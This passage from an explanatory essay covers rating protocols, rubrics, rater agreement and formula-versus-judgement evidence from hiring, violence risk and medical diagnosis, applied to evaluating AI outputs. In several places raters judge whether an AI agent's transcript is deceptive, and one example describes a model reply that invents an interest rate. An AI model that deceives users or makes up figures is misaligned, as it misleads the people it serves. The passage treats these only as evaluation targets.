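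The words "both" and "at least one" in the example are its *decision rule*, which turns the answers into a label. Without one, whoever applies the criteria has to improvise. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from language models acting as judges. One task required a real NFL quarterback and a screenplay format. Both replies failed the quarterback requirement, so the judge counted the satisfied items and chose the reply that met four out of five. In another case both replies met every item, and the judge made up an extra criterion to separate them. A human rater would face the same problem. Shah and colleagues dealt with part of it by marking some elements as non-negotiable, such as recommending urgent evaluation when a case calls for it, and others as flexible, such as the order of topics.

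The two borderline examples differ in only one fact, so the rater can see that this fact decides the label. She would have learned less from an obvious lie and an obviously harmless reply, because she would have labelled both correctly anyway.

### The value of "unclear"

The protocol rater in the coding case had no way to record that the transcript was silent on motive, so she wrote "not deceptive". With her invented error rates, that non-flag had a likelihood ratio of only 0.51. Now suppose she can answer "unclear", and that she does so for 30% of deceptive transcripts and 18% of honest ones:

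| Her answer | Share of deceptive transcripts | Share of honest transcripts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 50% | 2% | 25 |
| Unclear | 30% | 18% | 1.7 |
| Not deceptive | 20% | 80% | 0.25 |

The rater's judgement hasn't improved, but her "not deceptive" label now reduces the odds of deception to a quarter of their previous value, rather than half, because it no longer includes the transcripts she couldn't settle. Her "unclear" label is now weak evidence of deception, and it also marks the transcripts where rerunning the agent would be most useful. Tired raters can use "unclear" to avoid deciding, so a team should check how often each person chooses it.

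### Training, double labelling and revision

Raters also need practice with the criteria. Shah and colleagues first tried out their scoring sheets with a trained patient actor, removed ambiguous and redundant items, and wrote a manual with definitions and examples. Their raters then scored the same consultations and reconciled their differences. The researchers finalized the criteria after this practice and before running the study.

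Two raters should label each item, or at least a sample, without seeing each other's answers. This catches slips and lets the team calculate kappa. The team has to calculate it from the raters' original answers, because agreement is always 100% once every dispute has been settled.

Teams settle disagreements between raters by majority vote, by discussion or by asking an expert to decide. Asking an expert can partly defeat the purpose of the criteria. If a senior reviewer decides every disputed item from overall impression, the hardest labels in a supposedly structured data set are her unstructured judgements, and the criteria explain only the easy ones.

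A disagreement can also mean that the instructions are at fault. As Röttger and colleagues point out in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, either a rater has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate. In the first case the team should retrain the rater, and in the second it should rewrite the guidelines. A rewrite changes what the label means, so the team has to review the items it has already labelled. It should also measure agreement on fresh items, because agreement on the ones that prompted the rewrite will overstate how well the new guidelines work.

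Teams sometimes change how criteria should be interpreted while rating is under way. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) asked diabetes specialists to rate written answers to patients' questions. During the rating period, they advised all the raters on how to interpret two of the criteria, including not to mark an explanation down on "actionability" when the question didn't call for next steps. The advice was sensible, but it may have changed what a low actionability score meant partway through the rating.

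### One set of posts, three sets of instructions

The clearest evidence that instructions can change labels comes from an experiment by Röttger and colleagues. They recruited 60 people in the UK through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20 that differed only in their instructions. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts, in the same order, as hateful or not hateful.

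| What the group received | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A request for their personal feeling about each post | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about "the criteria for hate speech", with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition said that a post is hate speech if it is abusive and targets a protected group, or members of one for belonging to it, but this didn't raise agreement. People still had to decide what counts as abusive, and they apparently relied on their own views, since the posts that divided them were much like the ones that divided the personal-feeling group. Agreement was 0.15 in the short-definition group and 0.78 in the group given detailed guidelines. Both groups answered the same question, so the gap comes from the guidelines and not from the question's wording.

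The gap would probably be smaller on an ordinary sample, because detailed instructions make the most difference in borderline cases. Röttger and colleagues deliberately chose posts on which three earlier raters had split two to one, and they note that people can agree very well on clear-cut posts even with minimal guidelines.

The experiment measured only agreement between raters. Nobody checked whether the 0.78 group's labels were right, and for hate speech it isn't obvious what "right" would mean. One possible test is to have the person who wrote the guidelines label a sample and count how often the raters' labels match. That would show whether the raters had understood the policy, but even perfect agreement wouldn't show whether the policy defines hate speech well.

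The first group's labels are still useful at a kappa of 0.20 if they are averaged. If we treat kappa as the reliability of a single rater, the formula for averages gives a reliability of 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.80 ÷ 20), or about 0.83, for the share of 20 people who found a post hateful. That share is therefore a fairly stable measure of how such people in general see the post, even though one person's verdict is weak evidence of it.

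### A short history of rating instructions

Researchers who built data sets of abusive posts ran into these problems before chatbots were common. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 11 such data sets. In 2016 Talat and Hovy gave raters 11 detailed criteria, but one asked whether a post used a "problematic" hashtag, which left raters to decide what counted as problematic. Raters for the 2017 data set from which Röttger's team later drew its 200 posts were given a brief definition and an explanatory paragraph, and had to guess at the poster's intent. By 2021 Vidgen and colleagues were writing very detailed guidelines and having an expert resolve disagreements. Social media companies had gone further still. A whistleblower revealed in March 2021 that Facebook's moderators worked from 300 pages of rules.

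Over the same years, other researchers took the opposite approach and deliberately asked raters for their personal reactions. One team collected toxicity judgements from 641 people on just 15 posts.

Developers of language models then made human judgement part of training, through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of outputs, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 review which found that most of the major papers on this method reported no agreement statistics in their methods sections, so readers can't tell whether the raters shared a standard.

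More recently, many evaluators have switched to rubrics made of yes/no questions. Zhang and colleagues discuss several benchmarks with human-written rubrics, including HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical replies. Their own benchmark, which covers chat, coding, science and safety, shows how much work can go into a rubric. Two annotators independently write between two and ten questions for each user request, each testing one requirement. They don't see the replies, so they can't shape the rubric around one they like. They include requirements that the user left unstated, such as rest breaks and accessible routes in a walking tour for elderly people. A senior reviewer then merges the two lists and keeps only the points of consensus, and the team spot-checks rubrics for safety and reasoning tasks against further replies.

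The merging makes each rubric cleaner, but it can discard a requirement that only the better annotator noticed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that yes/no questions are less suited to creative writing, where quality comes in degrees.

### Following bad criteria carefully

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the quality of the criteria affects human raters' choices. Two annotators experienced in evaluating language models chose the better reply in each of 100 pairs. Their choices matched the benchmark's labels 92% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61% of the time with rubrics written by Google's Gemini, where guessing would give 50%. A verdict therefore had a likelihood ratio of 11.5 with the human-written rubrics and 1.6 with Gemini's.

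The same people used a structured procedure both times, so the structure can't account for the difference. In one example, a user asks what savings of 120,000 will produce over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human-written rubric rewarded a reply that noticed the missing rate and asked for it. The model-written rubric scored the arithmetic under whatever rate the reply had assumed, so a reply that made up a rate of 3% passed and one that asked for the rate failed. Raters who followed the model-written rubric would agree with each other but be wrong.

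Missing criteria also cause errors. When Zhang and colleagues gave another Gemini model only two of the human-written questions for each pair, it chose correctly 75.4% of the time, compared with 85.3% when it had eight. The judge in this test was a model, but a person who checked only the listed criteria would miss the same things.

The study was small, with two annotators and 100 pairs, but a gap of 31 points is too large to be luck. The pairs were also unusually hard. The researchers had picked many of them because the worse reply was longer, better formatted or more confident in tone, and a good checklist should help most with pairs like these. Nobody judged the pairs without a rubric, so the study can't show whether the good rubric improved on the annotators' overall judgement or whether the bad one made it worse.

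### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

Detailed guidelines can bring 20 crowdworkers to a kappa of 0.78, but experts with a shared rubric will not necessarily agree. Jafari and colleagues tested expert agreement on replies to messages describing mental health problems. The research team wrote the messages, varying how severe the problem was and how directly the person described it. Four language models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) generated 90 replies each, 360 in all.

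Three certified psychiatrists scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, with written descriptions of the scores in front of them. Beforehand they had spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales together, scoring practice replies and discussing their differences. They didn't know which model had written which reply. Afterwards each explained in a 45- to 60-minute interview how they had made their decisions.

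| Factor | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |

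Reliability below 0.40 is poor on the scale that Jafari and colleagues use. If a developer sent each reply to whichever of the three psychiatrists was free, the resulting boundaries scores, with a reliability of 0.087, could not correlate more than about 0.3 (the square root of 0.087) with any other quality, including whether the reply helped anyone.

According to the paper's abstract, the psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm, but in the detailed results they disagreed slightly more about replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations. Scores for those replies typically lay 0.602 points from the three psychiatrists' average, compared with 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), the topic with the least disagreement. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but only 0.137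 of a point on a five-point scale. It is more worrying that disagreement was high on every topic, including those where a bad reply could lead to a death.

Much of the disagreement was systematic, even though both experts had read the same rubric. On boundaries, which covers how clearly a reply states the limits of an AI, Expert C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, while Expert A spread scores over 3, 4 and 5. Of the 170 replies that Expert A gave a 4, Expert C gave 163 a 2. According to the interviews, Expert C would give a high score only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not from a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

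Their wider priorities differed too. Expert A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, and counted a safe but cold reply as a failure if the user closed the chat and never tried again. Expert C looked for cultural context and worried that a model can't know how isolated a user is or whom else they might consult. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the three hold coherent clinical philosophies and that one score can't satisfy them all.

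That conclusion is well supported for boundaries, where a plainly stated rule matches a striking pattern of scores. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance, was −0.203 for boundaries. A constant gap in strictness is enough to produce a negative value, so this result does not show that the psychiatrists ranked the replies in opposite orders. If one person gave every reply a 4 and another gave every reply a 2, alpha would be close to −1, although neither had ranked any reply above another.

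The evidence that Expert C had one coherent outlook across all the factors is weaker. Jafari and colleagues say that C was the strictest on quality and also saw the most potential harm, with average harm scores above 4.7. But the methods section describes 5 as the best score on every factor. If that includes the harm factors, C saw very little harm and so was not consistently strict.

The rubric also seems not to have fully structured the psychiatrists' thinking. Their scores for severity of harm and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.914, even though a reply can carry a small risk of a terrible outcome. Some correlation is natural, because a harmless reply does well on both. Jafari and colleagues infer that the psychiatrists formed an overall sense of risk and based both scores on it, in which case the two scores record the same unstructured judgement.

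Only three psychiatrists took part, all trained in the United States. Nobody rated the replies without the rubric, so the study can't show what effect the rubric had on their agreement. It does show that certified experts can still fail to reach usable agreement with a detailed rubric and a joint practice session.

### Noise and principled disagreement

It matters whether experts disagree because they are inconsistent or because they hold different standards, since averaging helps only with the first. If two psychiatrists apply the same standard and each makes random slips, the average of their scores is closer to what they both mean. If one requires an explicit disclaimer and the other doesn't, a 2 and a 4 average to a 3, and neither of them thinks the reply deserves a 3. With more psychiatrists on each side the average would become very precise and still represent nobody's opinion. (It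 might be a fair compromise, but then somebody should choose it as one.)

The three psychiatrists scored each reply only once, so we can't tell how consistently each of them scored. Goldberg's clinicians lost accuracy by using their own cues inconsistently, and these psychiatrists presumably did too. Interviewing them wouldn't reliably show how much, because people are often wrong about how they reached a judgement. A better test would be to have each psychiatrist rescore 50 of the replies a month later. A psychiatrist who repeats her old scores but differs from her colleagues has a different standard, whereas one whose scores differ from her old ones about as much as from her colleagues' is mostly adding noise.

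Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would have led the three experts to agree. They think longer training might just make experts conform to one another. Adjudication assumes a correct answer, which may not exist. Expert B said, "There's no blood test for a good response." To settle the dispute over boundaries, one psychiatrist would have to abandon a clinical philosophy.

The claim about abandoning a philosophy seems too strong. People can apply a standard they wouldn't have chosen, as judges do when they enforce a law they would have voted against. Röttger and colleagues asked the group with the detailed guidelines to set their own feelings aside, and that group had by far the highest agreement. A developer could replace the five-point boundaries scale with a yes/no question about whether the reply says that it comes from an AI and not from a professional. Experts A and C would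 then give the same answer to almost every reply.

They would still disagree about whether a good reply needs such a statement, but the disagreement would arise in the meeting where someone picks the questions, rather than in the scores. That is better in one respect, because outsiders can read a written rule and object to it, whereas they can't see the choice in an average. But the high agreement would show only that the raters can spot a disclaimer, not that disclaimers are good for patients. A reader who saw only the kappa might easily take it as evidence that they are.

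Jafari and colleagues prefer to keep the disagreement visible. They suggest that experts state their clinical outlook before they begin, and that developers keep the scores for each outlook separate. A crisis line could then give more weight to the experts whose approach suits its callers. This is harder for a general chatbot, because its developers can't know whether the next user is in danger or just curious.

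### Why some panels agree more

Other groups of clinicians have rated AI answers with written criteria, and their agreement varies widely. Guo and colleagues had six senior diabetes specialists rate 288 answers, half written by the specialists and half by a system built on GPT-5.1. Three specialists rated each answer on six qualities, and none rated their own answers. The single-rater ICC for overall quality was 0.272, similar to the psychiatrists' figures. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, had five senior practitioners score reports that 16 language models and 60 physicians wrote on 60 real cases. They report ICCs of 0.748 to 0.940 across nine dimensions and call the ratings highly reliable.

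Those last figures are for the average of five raters. Converted to a single rater, they come to roughly 0.37 to 0.76:

| Study | Single-rater ICC | Averaged ICC |
|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues, 3 raters per reply | 0.087 to 0.295 | 0.223 to 0.556 |
| Guo and colleagues, 3 raters per answer | 0.087 to 0.324 | 0.223 to 0.590 |
| Xie and colleagues, 5 raters per report | about 0.37 to 0.76 (calculated) | 0.748 to 0.940 |

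So averaging explains only part of the contrast, and the rated material probably explains much of the rest. An ICC rises when some items are plainly worse than others, and some of the models that Xie and colleagues tested were very bad. One diagnosed the same lung condition in 42 of 60 cases, including those of a kidney patient and a woman with metastatic breast cancer. Experts can agree that such a report deserves a low score without sharing a subtle standard. Agreement was highest on the Western diagnosis, which is also more a matter of fact.

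When Xie and colleagues looked only at the physicians' reports, the averaged ICCs fell to between 0.643 and 0.897, or about 0.26 to 0.64 for a single rater. On instructions for taking the medicine, the ICC was 0.645 for the models' reports and 0.643 for the physicians', but 0.748 when the two were combined. Mixing two groups of different quality creates differences between items that every rater can see, which raises the ICC even though the raters aren't judging more carefully.

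The same thing happened in the diabetes study. The specialists gave the AI answers 4.37 on average and their fellow clinicians' answers 3.58. They agreed far less about which answers were best within each set, where the single-rater ICC for overall quality was 0.154 for the AI answers and 0.045 for the clinicians' answers. Much of the 0.272 therefore seems to reflect agreement that the AI answers were better.

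It can also explain why clinical accuracy had the lowest ICC of the six qualities, 0.087, even though one would expect it to be the easiest to agree on. Empathy and actionability had the highest, 0.324. Most answers were broadly correct, so accuracy scores varied less than empathy scores and there was less for the raters to agree about. The low figure means that a single specialist's accuracy score is a poor guide for choosing between two competent answers, which is usually the choice developers face when they compare their newest models. It doesn't prove that diabetes specialists can't recognise a factual error.

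## What happened when both kinds of judgement were tested on the same cases outside AI?

None of the clinicians who scored AI answers with a rubric also scored them without one, so their figures can't show which method is more accurate. Researchers in psychology and medicine have compared the two for more than seventy years, usually by checking both against a later outcome or test result, such as a student's grades, a new arrest or a blood clot on a scan. Fixed rules are more accurate than people at predicting job performance and crime, but mostly not at medical diagnosis.

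### The same information, combined two ways

Paul Meehl began the argument in 1954. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021), in *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*, recount his claim that there are only two ways to combine what a clinician knows about a patient: applying an explicit rule, such as an equation or a table, or thinking the case over and deciding. Researchers now call the first way *mechanical* or *statistical* and the second *clinical*, even when no clinician is involved. Meehl found 20 studies that had compared the two, and in all but one the mechanical predictions were "either approximately equal or superior" to the clinical ones.

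That wording counts ties and wins together. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) does the same. It covers 136 studies and calls the mechanical method "almost invariably equal to or superior" to the clinical one. A reader could easily take either sentence to mean that human judgement nearly always does worse.

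*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) compared clinicians' predictions with mechanical prediction, in which a formula combines the information, across studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. It was substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the clinicians were substantially more accurate in 6% to 16%. In roughly half the studies, there was little difference between the two.

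The most useful figures for comparing effect sizes come from hiring and university admissions. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies. The judges were assessors, counsellors and academic staff, many of whom knew the job or the institution well. With one partial exception, they could see everything the formula used, and they often had more information. The table gives the average correlation between each kind of prediction and what happened later.

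| Outcome | Formula | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Kuncel and colleagues describe the gap on job performance as an improvement of more than 50%, which is true of the correlations: 0.44 for the formula and 0.28 for the assessor. The gap looks smaller in a choice between two applicants. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the higher-scoring applicant in a random pair is the better worker about 65% of the time with the formula and about 59% with the assessor. These rates correspond to likelihood ratios of about 1.8 and 1.4. Neither is strong evidence about a particular person, though a firm that hires thousands of people would notice the difference.

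Human judges had the higher correlation in only one of the 25 samples. In that 1964 study, faculty members' ratings of 38 students correlated 0.74 with the outcome, compared with 0.54 for the formula. The faculty also had access to a record of achievement that the formula left out. The near-tie in the table's last row depends on those 38 students, because without them the human judges' average correlation drops from 0.46 to about 0.38.

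Most of the formulas were regressions, which may have given them an unfair advantage over the judges. A regression chooses the weights that best fit its sample, including its chance patterns, so it predicts less well for the next batch of applicants. Kuncel and colleagues corrected for this, and under their strictest correction the formula's lead disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though it never reversed. But in eight of the samples, the researchers estimated no weights and simply added or averaged the applicants' scores, counting each one equally, so the formula couldn't have been fitted to chance patterns. Its correlations were still 0.07 to 0.17 higher than the judges' in all eight.

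Cowley and colleagues' warning about points chosen by feel still holds, but even a crude sum can do better than a person combining the same scores in their head. According to Kuncel and colleagues, changing the weights in a weighted sum barely affects how well it predicts, unless a weight goes from positive to negative. In a rubric, counting an item in the wrong direction is therefore a much bigger problem than giving it two points when it deserves three.

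### Where the human judges lose accuracy

Kuncel and colleagues explain the gap with the *lens model*, developed by the psychologist Egon Brunswik. It extends the sum that described the inconsistency of Goldberg's clinicians:

judge's accuracy = G × R<sub>e</sub> × R<sub>s</sub> + C × √(1 − R<sub>e</sub>²) × √(1 − R<sub>s</sub>²)

R<sub>e</sub> is the correlation between the best weighted sum of the cues and the outcome. R<sub>s</sub> is how consistently the judge follows her own usual weights. G is how closely a sum using her weights agrees with the best weighted sum. C measures her insight into individual cases. It is the correlation between her departures from her usual weights and the part of the outcome that the best weighted sum fails to predict.

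Suppose that R<sub>e</sub> is 0.44, as for job performance, and that an assessor has a G of 0.80, an R<sub>s</sub> of 0.80 and no special insight (C = 0). Her accuracy is 0.80 × 0.44 × 0.80, or 0.28. The assessor's values are invented, but they show that fairly good weights applied fairly consistently are enough to produce the gap that Kuncel and colleagues found. To match the formula, she would need a C of about 0.29, which means that the exceptions she made for applicants would have to show a real tendency to be right. Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis found that C is usually zero or very small.

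These studies didn't test whether written criteria help a person classify something. They mainly changed how scores were combined, which is only one of the things a labelling protocol can specify. Many of the scores that went into the formulas were human judgements from interviews and group exercises. Kuncel and colleagues take the wider research to show that people are good at gathering information and worse at combining it. A team could use that to argue for adding up a rater's answers by rule, but it doesn't show whether a definition would help her answer "did the agent intend to mislead?" any better.

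### Predicting violence

Risk assessment comes closer to that question, because many of its tools structure the assessor's work before the ratings are combined. These tools list the risk factors to consider and give instructions for rating each one. *Actuarial* tools then combine the ratings into a score by formula, while *structured professional judgement* tools leave that step to the assessor.

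Early reviews found that psychiatrists predicted violence poorly without any such help. John Monahan estimated in 1981, from the five studies then available, that clinicians were right at most a third of the time. In 1983 the American Psychiatric Association cited findings like these to argue before the US Supreme Court that psychiatrists shouldn't testify about a defendant's long-term dangerousness at all. The Court rejected the argument because it didn't believe that psychiatrists in particular could know so little about the subject. It treated membership of the profession as evidence of skill.

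Monahan's figure doesn't show that the predictions were worthless, however. It is the share of people predicted to be violent who later were, which depends on the base rate. If one person in ten becomes violent and a third of those flagged do, then a flag has moved the odds from 1 to 9 to 1 to 2, a likelihood ratio of 4.5. If one in three becomes violent anyway, the same figure gives a ratio of 1, and the flags contain no information. (Both base rates are invented.)

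Modern tools also look less impressive by the same measure. According to a summary of the research by Palo Alto University, about 41% of the people whom tools for violent offending classify as high risk go on to commit a violent offence. *Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence* (2023) argues that excessive false positives discredited the old clinical predictions, and that saying today's tools are better than practitioners is an oversimplification. Comparing two percentages from populations with different base rates can't settle that dispute, so both methods need to be tested on the same people.

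Until recently, surprisingly few studies had tested both kinds of judgement on the same cases. In 2021, Viljoen and colleagues examined the nine systematic reviews on the subject. All nine favoured structured assessment, but none had directly compared structured tools with unstructured judgement. Two-thirds of the 46 underlying studies of unstructured judgement dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious flaws. Many hadn't recorded a prediction and instead treated the decision to release or detain someone as one, although a court or hospital may detain a person for reasons other than expecting violence.

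*Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 31 studies that directly compared the two, covering 45,673 risk judgements. Total scores on the tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unstructured judgements did. The advantage held across populations and settings, and it remained after the researchers allowed for the studies' risk of bias.

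This is good evidence that the older conclusion wasn't just a product of poor studies. With so many judgements, though, even a small difference can be statistically significant. One reason not to expect a huge difference is that the American Psychological Association claimed only "a modest advantage" for structured tools, even in a 2011 court brief arguing against unstructured prediction.

It is harder to say how much of the advantage comes from structuring the assessor's own judgement. A total score involves a list of factors, rating instructions and addition, so comparing it with unstructured judgement tests all three together. Tools based on structured professional judgement keep the list and the rating instructions but let the assessor combine the ratings. In the research that Palo Alto University summarises, their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of actuarial tools. If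 the whole advantage came from addition, the actuarial tools should have been clearly more accurate. This suggests that naming the factors and defining their ratings helps in its own right, although a non-significant difference does not prove that the two kinds of tool are equally accurate.

The judgements classed as unstructured in these comparisons also vary in how much structure they have. *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* points out that clinicians may impose a structure of their own, which varies between clinicians and sometimes from patient to patient. If an experienced assessor always works through the same eight unwritten questions, her judgement still counts as unstructured. Tools probably add less to her judgement than to that of a colleague who relies on how an interview felt.

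### Doctors against diagnostic rules

The most substantial contrary evidence comes from medicine. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) collected 31 studies in which doctors and a prediction rule assessed the same patients for the same condition, and an objective test or follow-up then showed who had it. The studies included 46 comparisons across 13 conditions, among them blood clots, broken ankles, appendicitis and malaria.

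A rule was plainly better in 9 of the 46. In those it missed about as many cases as the doctors did and raised fewer false alarms. The doctors were plainly better in at least 8. In six of these the rule missed more cases without raising fewer false alarms, and in two, both on ankle injuries, it raised more false alarms without catching significantly more fractures. In another four, each side did better on one kind of error and worse on the other. The remaining 25 were ties or further wins for the doctors. (The tally follows from the counts that Sanders and colleagues give. In five of the 46 comparisons, the doctors also had access to the rule's result.)

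Much of this comes down to where each side drew the line between a flag and a pass. Three of the studies tested rules for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, on patients in emergency departments. Runyon and colleagues and Kabrhel and colleagues published theirs in 2005, and Kline and colleagues followed in 2008. Their error rates give these likelihood ratios:

| Study | Who or what judged | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Ratio of a flag | Ratio of a non-flag |
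|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runyon (2,477 patients) | Doctors | 69% | 28% | 2.5 | 0.43 |
| | Wells score | 62% | 25% | 2.5 | 0.51 |
| | Charlotte rule | 36% | 11% | 3.3 | 0.72 |
| Kabrhel (607 patients) | Doctors | 54% | 24% | 2.3 | 0.61 |
| | Wells score, low cut-off | 79% | 43% | 1.8 | 0.37 |
| | Wells score, higher cut-off | 59% | 22% | 2.7 | 0.53 |
| Kline (8,138 patients) | Doctors | 71% | 31% | 2.3 | 0.42 |
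| | PERC rule | 96% | 75% | 1.3 | 0.16 |

Kabrhel's study applied two cut-offs to the same patients' Wells scores. At the lower cut-off, the score caught far more clots than the doctors did but raised nearly twice as many false alarms. At the higher cut-off, it was slightly better than the doctors on both measures. Whether the score beats the doctors on sensitivity or on false alarms therefore depends partly on the choice of cut-off.

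The PERC rule is an extreme case. Doctors use it to decide who can safely skip further tests, so its designers made it flag almost everyone. A flag means very little, but when the rule passes a patient, the odds of a clot drop to about a sixth of what they were. In the same study, the doctors' own judgement was more informative than the rule when they flagged a patient, but much less reassuring when they passed one. Sanders and colleagues conclude that the better method depends on how much harm a missed diagnosis does compared with a false alarm.

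The comparisons also did not fully separate the doctors' judgement from the rules. The Wells score includes the doctor's opinion on whether another diagnosis is less likely than a clot, and the table uses that opinion as the human judgement for Kabrhel's study. In 33 of the 46 comparisons, the doctors filled in a form that recorded findings systematically, often the same findings that the rule used. They gave their judgement without such a form in only 8. Sanders and colleagues think the forms may have made the doctors more accurate.

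Of the 31 studies, 27 were at high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects. The most common problems tend to favour the rule, so they can't easily explain why the doctors did well. For example, researchers often worked out a rule's score afterwards from patients' records, and may have known the diagnosis when they did so.

The ankle studies have a flaw that favours the doctors. The doctors probably knew that the patients would get an X-ray anyway, or that they could order one, so they risked nothing by calling an ankle unbroken. In a randomised trial, emergency physicians X-rayed 99.6% of patients when they decided for themselves and 79% when they applied the Ottawa Ankle Rules, the standard rule for such injuries. Cowley and colleagues add that before the rule existed, most doctors ordered these X-rays while believing that a fracture was highly unlikely. The rule made doctors more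 willing to act on their judgement, which may already have been sound.

### Why the results differ

Testing the two methods on different cases can't explain the difference between hiring and medicine, because the hiring studies gave both methods much the same information. The older work on violence, which was also unfavourable to people, did have that problem, but the tools kept their lead when Viljoen's team restricted the evidence to direct comparisons.

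Feedback explains more of the gap between human judgement and algorithms, and an experiment supports this. In 2018 Dressel and Farid gave online workers short descriptions of real defendants and asked who would reoffend. The workers had no training but were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. However, they learned the right answer after each of their 50 predictions, which practising clinicians almost never do. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment under similar conditions and got nearly the same result. In three other data sets the algorithms were more accurate than people, and the gap was especially wide when participants got no immediate feedback.

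Emergency doctors are more like the workers who got feedback. A scan often shows within hours whether a patient had a clot, whereas a hiring panel waits months to see how someone performs. Feedback fits the pattern, but these diagnostic studies didn't compare doctors who got it with doctors who didn't, so it can't be taken as the whole explanation.

The evidence is weaker than one might expect for the usual defence of experienced judgement, which is that a person can see things a rule can't. Kuncel's judges often had extra information and were still less accurate than the rule. Lin and colleagues found that algorithms also beat people when both had a richer set of risk factors, so more information isn't automatically an advantage for the person. The faculty members who beat the formula in 1964 had an extra record, but one study of 38 students can't show that the record was the reason. A doctor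 who examines a patient may notice something decisive that no rule includes, but this improves her overall accuracy only if she can recognise such cases without also making exceptions for patients who only seem unusual.

How thoroughly a rule has been tested also matters. Sanders and colleagues accepted only rules that researchers had tested on patients from a different time, place or setting than the patients used to build them. Researchers tested many of the hiring formulas less strictly, by estimating from the original sample how well the weights would work on new applicants. Cowley and colleagues place rules untested on new patients at the lowest level of evidence and, with rare exceptions, advise against using them in practice.

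Even a well-tested rule doesn't perform the same everywhere. The Wells score for deep vein thrombosis, a clot usually in the leg, was compared with doctors' judgement six times. It raised fewer false alarms than the doctors in three comparisons, tied with them in one, and missed more cases in two. The rule was the same each time, so the results must have differed because of the doctors, the patients or the way the studies were run.

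The choice of outcome and measure accounts for some of the remaining disagreement. Kuncel's correlations measure how well a judge ranked people and don't depend on a cut-off. Sanders and colleagues counted errors after each side had applied a cut-off, so a rule that ranked patients slightly better could still tie or lose if its cut-off was in the wrong place. The outcome can also be noisy. Supervisors' ratings of job performance, for example, are human judgements, and Kuncel and colleagues show that if their reliability were 0.60, observed correlations of 0.25 and 0.30 would correspond to true ones of 0.32 and 0.39. Random noise in the outcome therefore shrinks the formula's measured advantage and can't have created it.

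The studies favour a fixed rule when the outcome comes late and has to be predicted from many weak cues, when the judge rarely learns how her cases turned out, and when someone has checked the rule against outcomes in a similar population. People do about as well as a rule when the answer comes quickly, when they have gathered the findings systematically, and when the available rule was built for another setting or a different balance of errors. Experience alone is not among the conditions that favour either one, and half the studies that Sanders and colleagues reviewed didn't report how experienced the doctors were.

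A reviewer who judges whether an AI agent meant to mislead its user can't check that judgement against a record, as psychiatrists who predicted violence could have done with arrests. The rater with the three-condition protocol can't cite the formulas' record as support either. Researchers showed that the formulas worked by comparing their results with grades, arrests and diagnoses, but nobody has compared her three conditions with anything.

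## Does overall judgement or a rubric identify better AI outputs?

Judgements of a language model's legal memo can't be checked against an outcome such as an arrest record or a scan. Researchers can instead have a model write outputs meant to differ in quality, then check whether judges put them in the intended order. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with 51 practising lawyers, who judged some tasks with a rubric and others from overall impression.

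The lawyers formed their overall impressions by *comparative judgement*, choosing the better of two items instead of scoring each one alone. The method goes back to L. L. Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people can compare two things more reliably than they can put a value on one. Education researchers later used it to mark essays.

### Thirty legal tasks

The tasks came from a private collection owned by Harvey, a legal AI company. They included drafting a closing checklist for a share purchase and finding weaknesses in an opponent's motion. Legal experts had written a separate rubric for each task, with points for required elements and deductions for faults such as invented facts.

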